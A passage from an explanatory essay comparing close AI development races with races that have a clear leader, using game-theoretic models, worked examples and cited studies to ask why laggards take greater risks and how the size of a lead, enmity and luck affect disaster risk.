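# Close AI races and races with a clear leader: which is more dangerous, and why laggards take greater risks

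## The question and the two opposing answers

In a technology race, companies or states compete to be the first to build or use a powerful new technology. Some of these technologies are so hazardous that one competitor's mistake would hurt all of them. Researchers disagree about whether a race is more dangerous when the competitors are level or when one is clearly ahead and another is trying to catch up.

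The atomic bomb is an early example. At secret meetings in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear reaction might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but physicists continued to worry until the Trinity test of 1945, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recount in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They ran the test anyway. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, even though igniting the atmosphere would have killed Americans as well as Germans.

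### The terms

An outcome that harms every competitor, whoever caused it, is a shared disaster. The disaster risk of a race is the probability that the race ends in one. Much of the recent work has artificial intelligence in mind. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for instance, model two AI firms and a disaster that would end the profits of both for good. Why would a firm court such a thing? Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the standard reason: a lab that speeds up keeps all of the improvement in its own odds of winning, but it counts only its own share of the extra hazard, because the rest falls on its rivals. (It falls on everyone else too. Neither model counts them.)

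Each competitor therefore faces a safety-speed trade-off, in which raising its chance of winning usually also raises its chance of causing a disaster. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

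Whether the AI race counts as close depends on which competitors are compared. A race is a tie when the sides are level, and it has a gap when one side, the leader, is ahead of the other, the laggard. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is a gap, while the American companies are close to a tie among themselves.

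Enmity measures how bad a rival's victory is for a competitor. The scale runs from 0, where the competitor does not mind at all, to 1, where the rival's victory is as bad as a shared disaster. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would hardly cut safety to catch up, but Russia might. At the high end of the scale, very large risks look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

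In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no competitor gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two labs can each race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing earns a lab one point more whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points each, although both would get 3 by going slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), it is how advocates of racing see the contest for advanced AI. The paper disputes this picture, arguing in part that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Other payoffs can produce different equilibria. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is in a middle range, all-out racing and a more restrained pattern they call pacing are both equilibria. In general, pacing means advancing capability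 no faster than the ability to make it safe.

### Why a tie might be worse, and why a gap might be

The case against a close race is that if one competitor spends a month on testing, another can use that month to pull ahead, so none of them can slow down without risking its position, even if all of them would rather be careful. Amodei made this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American ones. If the United States and China were "neck and neck at every stage", he said, basically nothing would stop either side from pushing on. But if America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its own systems safe and still be in front. Using time this way, for safety work while rivals catch up, is called spending a lead.

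Anthropic's *2028* extends the argument to governments, which may hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version, in which teams that know each other's strength take fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is to the leader. The complaint is also common inside the industry. In September 2026, Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who felt they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

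All this assumes that the lead is long enough for the leader to use some of it on safety. In Amodei's example, the leader has eighteen months to use, but by November 2026 he was describing American companies as rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month pause would use up at least half of that lead. Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time safety needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far too short for that.

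One argument that a gap between competitors is more dangerous rests on the laggard's incentives. A competitor that is behind will probably lose if it plays safe, so its best hope may be to deploy what it already has, at the limit of what it understands, and rely on luck. If it catches up in knowledge, it has a fair chance of winning without the gamble and can get the same performance at lower risk, so it becomes more careful. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those who are level have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those who are hopelessly behind give up. Those in between know that they can still win, but only by cheating.

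In their model, a gap is more dangerous than a close race only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology, though inferior, gives it a real chance of winning. If either condition fails, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises when it draws level. People who describe laggards as "desperate" focus on motive, so they can easily overlook that a laggard also needs technology useful enough to gamble on.

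The two arguments are about different competitors, so both can be true of the same race. A wider gap could make the leader more careful and also make the laggard more reckless. The overall risk of disaster then depends on which change is larger and how much damage each side can do. The laggard's recklessness may also affect the leader's behavior. Stafford and colleagues find that a leader sometimes takes more risk to finish the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

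### Recklessness, disaster risk and policy

People who argue about AI races often confuse three questions. The first is whether the leader or the laggard takes more risk in a given decision. The second is whether a close race or one with a clear leader carries the higher risk of disaster over its whole course. The third is whether it would be wise to widen or narrow the gap on purpose.

The disaster risk depends on more than how reckless the competitors are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader with a comfortable margin tests carefully and has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster during the race. The laggard skips every test, but its technology is so weak that it has only a 0.1 percent chance of causing one. If the two chances are independent, the disaster risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.999), or about 2.1 percent.

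If the laggard catches up, it becomes slightly more careful and runs half the tests. The former leader no longer has time for all of them, so it also runs half. Both now have powerful technology, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The disaster risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 9.8 percent. This is more than four times the risk before the laggard caught up, even though the laggard was most reckless when it was behind.

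The result depends heavily on how weak the lagging technology is. Suppose the laggard had skipped the same tests, but its system had been strong enough to carry a 15 percent chance of disaster. The race with a gap would then have had a disaster risk of 1 − (0.98 × 0.85), about 16.7 percent, and catching up would have reduced the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also find that risk is often lowest when the laggard is very weak, but for a different reason. Such a laggard could still cause harm, but it has so little chance of winning that it does not deploy.

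A longer race can also carry a higher total risk of disaster even if each decision in it is safer. Thirty decisions that each carry a 1 percent chance of disaster produce a total risk of about 26 percent, while three decisions at 5 percent each produce a total risk of about 14 percent.

Even if policymakers knew which arrangement was safer, trying to bring it about would raise other problems. Helping a weak laggard towards a tie may first make it a capable laggard, the kind that takes greater risks. Widening a gap has drawbacks that depend on the method. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its rival back, and that the more it accelerates, the less time it has to be careful. He therefore favoured export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026),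 he conceded that being ahead gives a company more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

Who wins the race also matters, separately from the risk of disaster. Anthropic's *2028* argues for locking in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because a neck-and-neck race discourages caution, but mainly because the Chinese government would use advanced AI for repression and military advantage. A reader could accept the second reason and still think the lead makes a disaster more likely, or reject it and still want the lead for safety. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as general advice to widen or close gaps. They suggest that reducing enmity, or giving both sides reasons not to deploy the most dangerous systems, may work better.

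### What the evidence can and cannot show

Mathematical models are the only kind of evidence that can compare the same race with and without a gap between competitors. A modeller changes only the starting positions and computes the disaster risk. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions, and the size of the computed risk means little. In Gan's model, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, but Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Some models also don't give a single prediction. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, find a range in which both racing and pacing can occur.

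Experiments with human participants mostly provide evidence about recklessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind made more unsafe choices, as the argument about laggards predicts. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the preregistered hypotheses. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment cannot show whether a close race or one with a clear leader is more likely to cause a shared disaster.

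Past races had real stakes, but each happened only once, so nobody can test how the Manhattan Project would have gone with Germany closer behind. No race has yet ended in a disaster on the scale that Teller feared, so researchers can only guess at that risk from cases of corner-cutting and near misses. The conduct of today's AI companies and governments is more relevant but harder to interpret. A trailing company may differ from a leading one in its money, the laws it faces and its managers' views, any of which could explain a difference in caution. Much of the testimony also comes from the competitors themselves, including Anthropic, which argues that America should keep its lead and is one of the companies that hold that lead.

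## Why a competitor who is behind gains from gambling

A gamble can lower a laggard's average performance and still raise its chance of winning, because in a winner-takes-all race a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. The leader gains from avoiding gambles, since anything that makes the result less predictable puts its lead at risk.

The economist Stephen Bronars made this argument about tournaments in an unpublished 1987 paper. Later authors put it in terms of variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader of a research race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In the two-firm model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average. *Strategic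 Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* similarly advises contestants in general to maximise variability from a weak position and minimise it from a strong one, though in some cases an intermediate level is best.

A laggard can also gamble by choosing a different method from the leader's. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, imagines two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, each testing one type of ceramic. If both pick the same ceramic, both succeed or both fail, and the gap between them stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ceramic A has a 50 percent chance of working and ceramic B has a 40 percent chance, and that the leader tests A. If the laggard tests B, it has a 20 percent chance of closing the gap by a step and a 30 percent chance of falling another step behind. The laggard can gain ground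 only by testing B, even though B is less likely to work. The leader would rather copy the laggard, as the front boat in a two-boat sailing race does when it "covers" the boat behind.

In Cabral's model, the laggard therefore chooses the less promising path more often than the leader does, so a large gap tends to grow. The result holds only when the two paths are almost equally good, because if one is much better, both laboratories take it.

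These gambles hurt only the gambler. A laboratory that bets on an odd ceramic risks only its own budget. To conclude that laggards endanger everyone because they gamble, one has to assume that the gambles open to them are hazardous to others. That assumption is plausible for skipping tests or deploying a poorly understood system, but much less so for trying an unusual research idea.

### A worked example

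Suppose a laggard is expected to finish G points behind, and the difference between the two final scores follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The laggard wins with probability Φ(−G/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If G is 2 and s is 1, the laggard wins 2.3 percent of the time. If a gamble doubles s to 2, it wins 15.9 percent of the time, even though its average score is no better.

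If the gamble carries a 10 percent chance of a shared disaster, in which nobody wins, the laggard's best choice depends on enmity, e. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1. If the laggard plays safe, it loses 97.7 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of −0.977e. If it gambles, it has a 10 percent chance of disaster and loses 84.1 percent of the time in the other 90 percent of cases, for an expected payoff of −0.1 − 0.757e. Gambling is better when 0.220e is more than 0.1, so enmity must be above about 0.45.

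The same calculation at other gaps gives these results:

| Gap | Chance of winning if it plays safe | Chance of winning if it gambles and no disaster occurs | Enmity above which it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | never |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.63 |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 0.83 |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

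A competitor that is level with its rival never gambles, because extra spread would add a risk of disaster and leave its chance of winning at 50 percent. A laggard 6 points behind has so little to gain that it gambles only if losing is almost as bad as disaster. The temptation is greatest at a moderate gap, here about 1.5 points. A competitor with an enmity of 0.5 gambles only when it is between about 0.8 and 2.3 points behind, so it would start gambling if it narrowed the gap from 4 points to 2, and stop if it then drew level.

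Enmity also affects how much danger a laggard will accept. At a gap of 2, a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 will take this gamble if the chance of disaster is below about 12 percent. The limit rises to about 50 percent at an enmity of 0.9 and about 86 percent at 1. The laggard ignores how the gamble affects the leader. With an enmity of 0.5 on both sides and a 10 percent chance of disaster, gambling raises the laggard's expected payoff by 0.01 and lowers the leader's by 0.16.

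This argument depends partly on the assumption that a laggard's gamble can cause a disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that the hazard comes from developing technology beyond what anyone has built before, so only the most advanced firm creates it. A firm in second place would then add no danger until it overtook the leader, however reckless it was.

The other assumption is that the gamble widens the spread of a competitor's score without raising its average. Suppose instead that cutting corners adds one point to the score for certain, with the same 10 percent chance of disaster. For a laggard 2 points behind, the chance of winning again rises from 2.3 to 15.9 percent, so it still cuts corners only if enmity is above 0.45. But a level competitor whose rival plays safe can now raise its chance from 50 to 84.1 percent, and it does so if enmity is above 0.28,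 which makes a tie more dangerous than a race with a clear leader. Most real corner-cutting probably has both effects, since skipping a month of tests gets a product out sooner and makes it less predictable. The argument about laggards is strongest where the unpredictability matters more than the time saved.

### Leaders and level competitors who gamble

Evenly matched competitors do not always play safe. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, modelled contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take a lot of risk and do little work. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that more risk makes the result depend more on luck and less on effort, so both contestants can work less. This motive would be weaker in a race where the extra risk could destroy both sides.

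The 2025 paper adds that two players who each wrongly believe they are the favourite can take less risk than players who judge their chances correctly. Risk-taking therefore depends on where competitors think they stand. By the same reasoning, two evenly matched rivals who each feared they were behind might both gamble.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two players who can influence how much the lead fluctuates, but not which way it moves on average. Patient players play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. The paper also gives a condition under which both take risks while the race is close, so that one of them soon becomes dominant.

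The number of competitors also matters. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) studies investment funds that compete over several periods to finish first. With multiple competitors, every fund begins by taking the maximum risk. In the last period, every fund except the leader still does, while the leader may reduce its risk to protect its position, depending on the size of its lead.

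When many equally good competitors race, each is in much the same position as a competitor who is behind. If ten of them have independent results that follow the same bell curve, the best of any competitor's nine rivals will on average finish about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. To win, each competitor has to beat a score that it would not normally reach. The rule that level competitors never gamble comes from an example with two competitors, and it may not hold among the several American AI companies that are close to level.

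Leaders sometimes gamble too. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) is named after the long, desperate throw that a losing American football team makes at the end of a game. It models two competitors who pay a continuing cost to stay in a contest. Each can make steady progress or choose a risky move that raises or lowers its progress at random. The final breakthrough comes at an unpredictable time and goes to whoever is ahead at that moment.

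As long as it stays in the race, the follower always chooses the risky move, however poor the average return. The leader never chooses it if it is on average no faster than steady progress, and always does if it is much faster. In between, the leader takes the risk only when it is so far ahead that the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky result would then end the race. A large lead can therefore make a leader bolder, contrary to what people who want to widen gaps for safety expect. But Liu's model has no disaster that would harm both competitors, and its leader can risk a setback because it would probably still be ahead afterwards.

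### When the laggard gives up

In many contests, a competitor who falls far behind stops trying instead of gambling, which economists call the discouragement effect. Beviá and Corchón give the example of a tennis match between one of them and Rafael Nadal. The economist would make very little effort because he would almost certainly lose, and Nadal would make very little effort because he wouldn't need to. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, identifies the same pattern in races, tugs-of-war, elimination contests and repeated fights over who holds a position. The discouragement effect helps to explain why competitors often spend much less in total than the prize is worth, and why they may fight violently in the early rounds.

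*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a classic 1983 article by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, includes a model in which two firms need a fixed number of steps to reach a patent. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Near the finish, firms that are level both take two steps per period. A firm that is one step behind chooses at random between quitting and taking two steps. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader slows to one step per period. When the firms start level, a burst of research is followed by a monopoly.

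According to Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower stays in the race because it hopes to get in front, and a fair chance of winning is not enough without that hope. Even a tiny head start can drive out a follower that has no way to overtake, although a lucky discovery might still have given the follower the patent. A more valuable patent keeps a firm that is one step behind competing over a longer stretch of the race, but does not bring back a firm that is two steps behind.

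In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. When they added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader made more effort than the follower, and efforts increased as the gap closed. If speed itself is the danger, this is a reason to prefer a gap, although a later laboratory test, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory only limited support.

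In Liu's model, the follower gambles while the gap is moderate and drops out once the gap passes a threshold. If the prize is larger relative to the cost of competing, the follower keeps gambling at gaps where it would otherwise have quit. If the risky move is worse, the follower quits at a smaller gap. If the risky move has no variance, the follower quits at the slightest gap, because its only reason to stay was the chance of a lucky jump.

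These models probably overstate how readily a hostile state would give up. A firm that abandons a patent race stops paying for research and loses nothing further. A state that abandons a weapons race also saves money, but if it fears its rival, it is still harmed by the rival's victory. In the worked example, it loses e whether it quits or finishes second. The discouragement effect is therefore better evidence about companies chasing a profitable product than about governments that see defeat as a threat to their survival.

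### Explanations that do not assume cool calculation

So far we have assumed that the laggard gambles because it has calculated that gambling pays. Such a laggard should stop once it draws level with a single rival, because the extra variance no longer helps. But the danger may remain, because the rival may start gambling instead. In the version of Liu's model where the risky move is a poor one, the leader plays safe but switches to gambling if the follower overtakes it, so the two competitors exchange roles.

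Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a different reason. People judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to take risks to avoid a sure loss. In one of the original experiments, 92 percent of respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses more on average. A laggard that measures itself against the leader sees itself as facing a loss, so it tends to gamble.

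Both this and calculation explain why participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. The two explanations predict different behavior when a laggard's position is hopeless. A calculating competitor that is 6 points behind sees that the gamble would hardly help, but one that cannot bear a certain loss may gamble anyway. The predictions can also differ once the laggard catches up. If the reference point is the rival's position, drawing level removes the loss and the competitor becomes careful. But a company that used to be far ahead may still compare itself with its old position, experience a tie as a defeat, and keep gambling.

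The organisation theorists James March and Zur Shapira proposed in 1992 that managers watch both their aspiration level, meaning the performance they hope for, and the point at which the organisation would fail. When they focus on the aspiration level, they take more risk the further they fall below it, but when they focus on survival, they become more careful as failure gets closer. A trailing company that is short of cash might therefore take fewer risks than one with rich backers.

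On this account, a company that has just reached its target takes little risk, but it takes more as it builds a cushion above the target. Contest theory usually predicts the reverse, since a leader with a bigger lead has more reason to protect it. A laggard can also raise its target. If it catches up and then decides that it ought to be winning, it is below its target again and has the same reason to take risks as before.

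The people who make the decision may also have more at stake than the organisation does. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses heads of state who know more than the public about a foreign intervention. Suppose a war is going badly, and the country would lose 20 units by settling now, while fighting on offers a 10 percent chance of losing nothing and a 90 percent chance of losing 50. The average loss from fighting on is 45, so the country should settle. But if the president will lose office after any defeat, the extra losses make no difference to him, and he gains from fighting on because it gives him a 10 percent chance of staying in power.

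March and Shapira expect caution near the point of failure, whereas Downs and Rocke's argument implies recklessness. They disagree less than they seem to, because the outcome depends on whether caution can still save the person deciding. A company running out of money can survive by spending less, but a president who will lose office after any defeat gains nothing from keeping the defeat small. If laggards gamble because their leaders will lose their jobs unless they win, closing the technological gap makes them safer only if it also secures those jobs. A chief executive whose board will accept nothing less than first place has the same reason to gamble in a tie as when the company was behind.

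## Models in which a close race is more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, presents the best-known model of a race towards a shared disaster. It assumes that skipping precautions simply makes a team faster and that the fastest team always wins, so a laggard cannot gamble on a lucky break in the way described so far. The danger comes from strong teams that undercut each other's precautions.

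### How the undercutting works

Each team has a capability, x, which measures how quickly it could build the technology without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is x − s. The team with the highest score wins and deploys its technology, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

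Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning at that level is worth almost s − Δ to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore undercuts the leader whenever s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being more than Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader can choose safety of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

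If enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the laggard can win by choosing 0.39. Winning would be worth 0.39 to the laggard, and losing only 0.25. The leader can win the race back by dropping to 0.48, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader is at 0.2 and the laggard at 0.1. To win from there, the laggard would have to go below 0.1, which would be worth less to it than the 0.1 it gets from losing. The leader therefore wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

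At the same enmity, other leads give these results:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

The leader also takes complete precautions whenever its lead is above 0.5. The laggard is less careful than the leader at every gap, as the argument about laggards predicts, but it becomes even less careful as it catches up. Its recklessness does no direct harm, because it never wins.

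Cutting corners doesn't change who wins, since the leader would also finish first if both teams took complete precautions. With a lead of 0.1, complete precautions would give the leader 1 instead of 0.2 and the laggard 0.5 instead of 0.1.

The model measures the lead, Δ, relative to how far complete safety would set a team back. With a lead of 1, the leader could take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none. If complete safety took five years, a six-month lead would make Δ 0.1. If it took one year, the same lead would make Δ 0.5, and the disaster risk at an enmity of 0.5 would fall from 80 percent to zero. Amodei and Lifland's disagreement about how much time safety needs would therefore matter a great deal.

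Because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply this to a proposed pledge by AI firms to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. Under the pledge, a firm has less to lose if a rival wins. If firms pledged half of the prize and valued the good causes as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall from, say, 0.5 to 0.25. With a lead of 0.1, the disaster risk would then fall from 80 to 60 percent. Firms might not trust the pledge, however, because the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

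### The number of teams and what they know

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A low µ means that teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners largely decides who wins. They then calculate the average disaster risk under three conditions: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows them all. Their formulas give these risks:

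| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

When all capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the lead. The best of n teams is on average µ/(n + 1) ahead of the runner-up. With µ = 1, that lead is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. If µ is below e, no lead is large enough for complete safety, and the average disaster risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

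Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which is less likely with more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the disaster risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources. In the model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

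*Racing to the Precipice* finds, counterintuitively, that teams are safest when none of them knows whether it is strong or weak. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this condition, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It is harder to argue that the AI companies of 2026 are close to it.

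Public knowledge of every team's capability can be safer or more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, depending on the enmity and on µ. In the table, public knowledge is safer at an enmity of 0.5 and more dangerous at an enmity of 1. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts corners if the runner-up is close. When each team knows only its own capability, its precautions depend on that capability and not on the actual gap to its rivals. The model's case against close races therefore applies only to competitors who know the race is close.

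### When luck also decides the race

A gap looks safe in this model because of three assumptions: the smallest lead decides who wins, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, and the laggard threatens to win but never gets to deploy. Because of the first assumption, at an enmity of 0.01, disaster is certain in an exact tie, but a lead of 0.01 removes the risk entirely. Real competitors don't know their positions that precisely. Teams also choose their safety level only once, so, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, they can't observe a rival and coordinate with it over time. In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues said the practical value of their results depended on whether more realistic models produced the same results.

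Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the first two assumptions. They keep the same scores and payoffs for two states, but let luck play a part in who wins. State i's chance of winning is

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the two scores, x − s, and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62 percent of the time when m is 5, 73 percent when it is 10 and 99 percent when it is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' model.

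Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching among many possible approaches, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more in those races.

Their equations also allow a direct comparison of ties and gaps. In an exact tie, each state chooses a safety of 2 divided by m times the enmity, or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Solving the equations for unequal states, with an enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, gives the rest of this table, which the article does not print:

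| Lead | Disaster risk if the tiniest edge decides | Disaster risk if m is 10 | Disaster risk if m is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 58% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

With a decisiveness of 10, a tie is still much more dangerous than a large gap, but a lead of 0.5 no longer removes the risk. The leader chooses a safety of 0.91 and the laggard 0.57. The laggard wins only 16 percent of the time but accounts for nearly half of the disaster risk.

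With a decisiveness of 4, the order is reversed and a gap is more dangerous than a tie, even though the model was built to study undercutting. The risks here are small, however. Level states take complete precautions, because cutting corners would gain them too little. The leader also takes complete precautions at every gap, but the laggard drops some of its own. Its precautions matter only if it wins, and it will probably lose, so it gives up little by dropping them.

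Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were far more confident that a bomb would work. American spending then rose drastically, and the United States later went ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's fears. But the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which could explain the hurry even if decisiveness had not changed.

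In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of contest to model two states that must either pause work on superintelligence or race. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, a figure based on surveys of experts. Unlike in the earlier models, a disaster can be much worse than losing.

Suppose the winner takes everything, decisiveness is 10, and a disaster does as much harm as a safe win does good. If the states are level, both race, and the disaster risk is 15 percent. If one state leads by 0.3, it pauses and only the laggard races. The laggard wins 18 percent of the time, so the disaster risk falls to about 3 percent.

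If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, evenly matched states may both pause, with no risk of disaster, or both race, with a 15 percent risk, depending on what each expects of the other. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the risk is about 6 percent. A gap is then safer than a tie if the tied states distrust each other, but more dangerous if they can rely on each other to pause.

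### Learning where a rival stands

Luck weakens competition between states that are level, so it also changes the effect of knowing a rival's position. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge makes states more careful when they are far apart, because the laggard sees that cutting corners will hardly help and the leader sees that it has room to be careful. When states are close together, the same knowledge leads them to cut their precautions sharply.

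Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are level gain less from cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability reacts more slowly because it can't tell whether its rival is out of reach, so it keeps cutting corners in case the race is close.

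The threshold of 6 is specific to that simulation and would change with the enmity and the range of capabilities. If luck plays a large enough part in the race, states take full precautions whatever they know. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, states that don't know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

Publishing a country's progress reduces the danger if it reveals a wide gap between rivals, but increases it if the gap is narrow. This makes the decision hard for a policymaker, because the size of the gap is secret. In a race that lasts for years, secrecy may also prevent rivals from seeing that a competitor has slowed down.

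Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the Americans would believe the gap was hopeless and give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, though nobody had proof, and the United States rapidly built up its own arsenal. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

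The missile race shows that a country can act like a laggard while it is ahead. It is weaker evidence about precautions, because it is an example of the United States building more missiles, not building them less carefully.

### When the loser's precautions also matter

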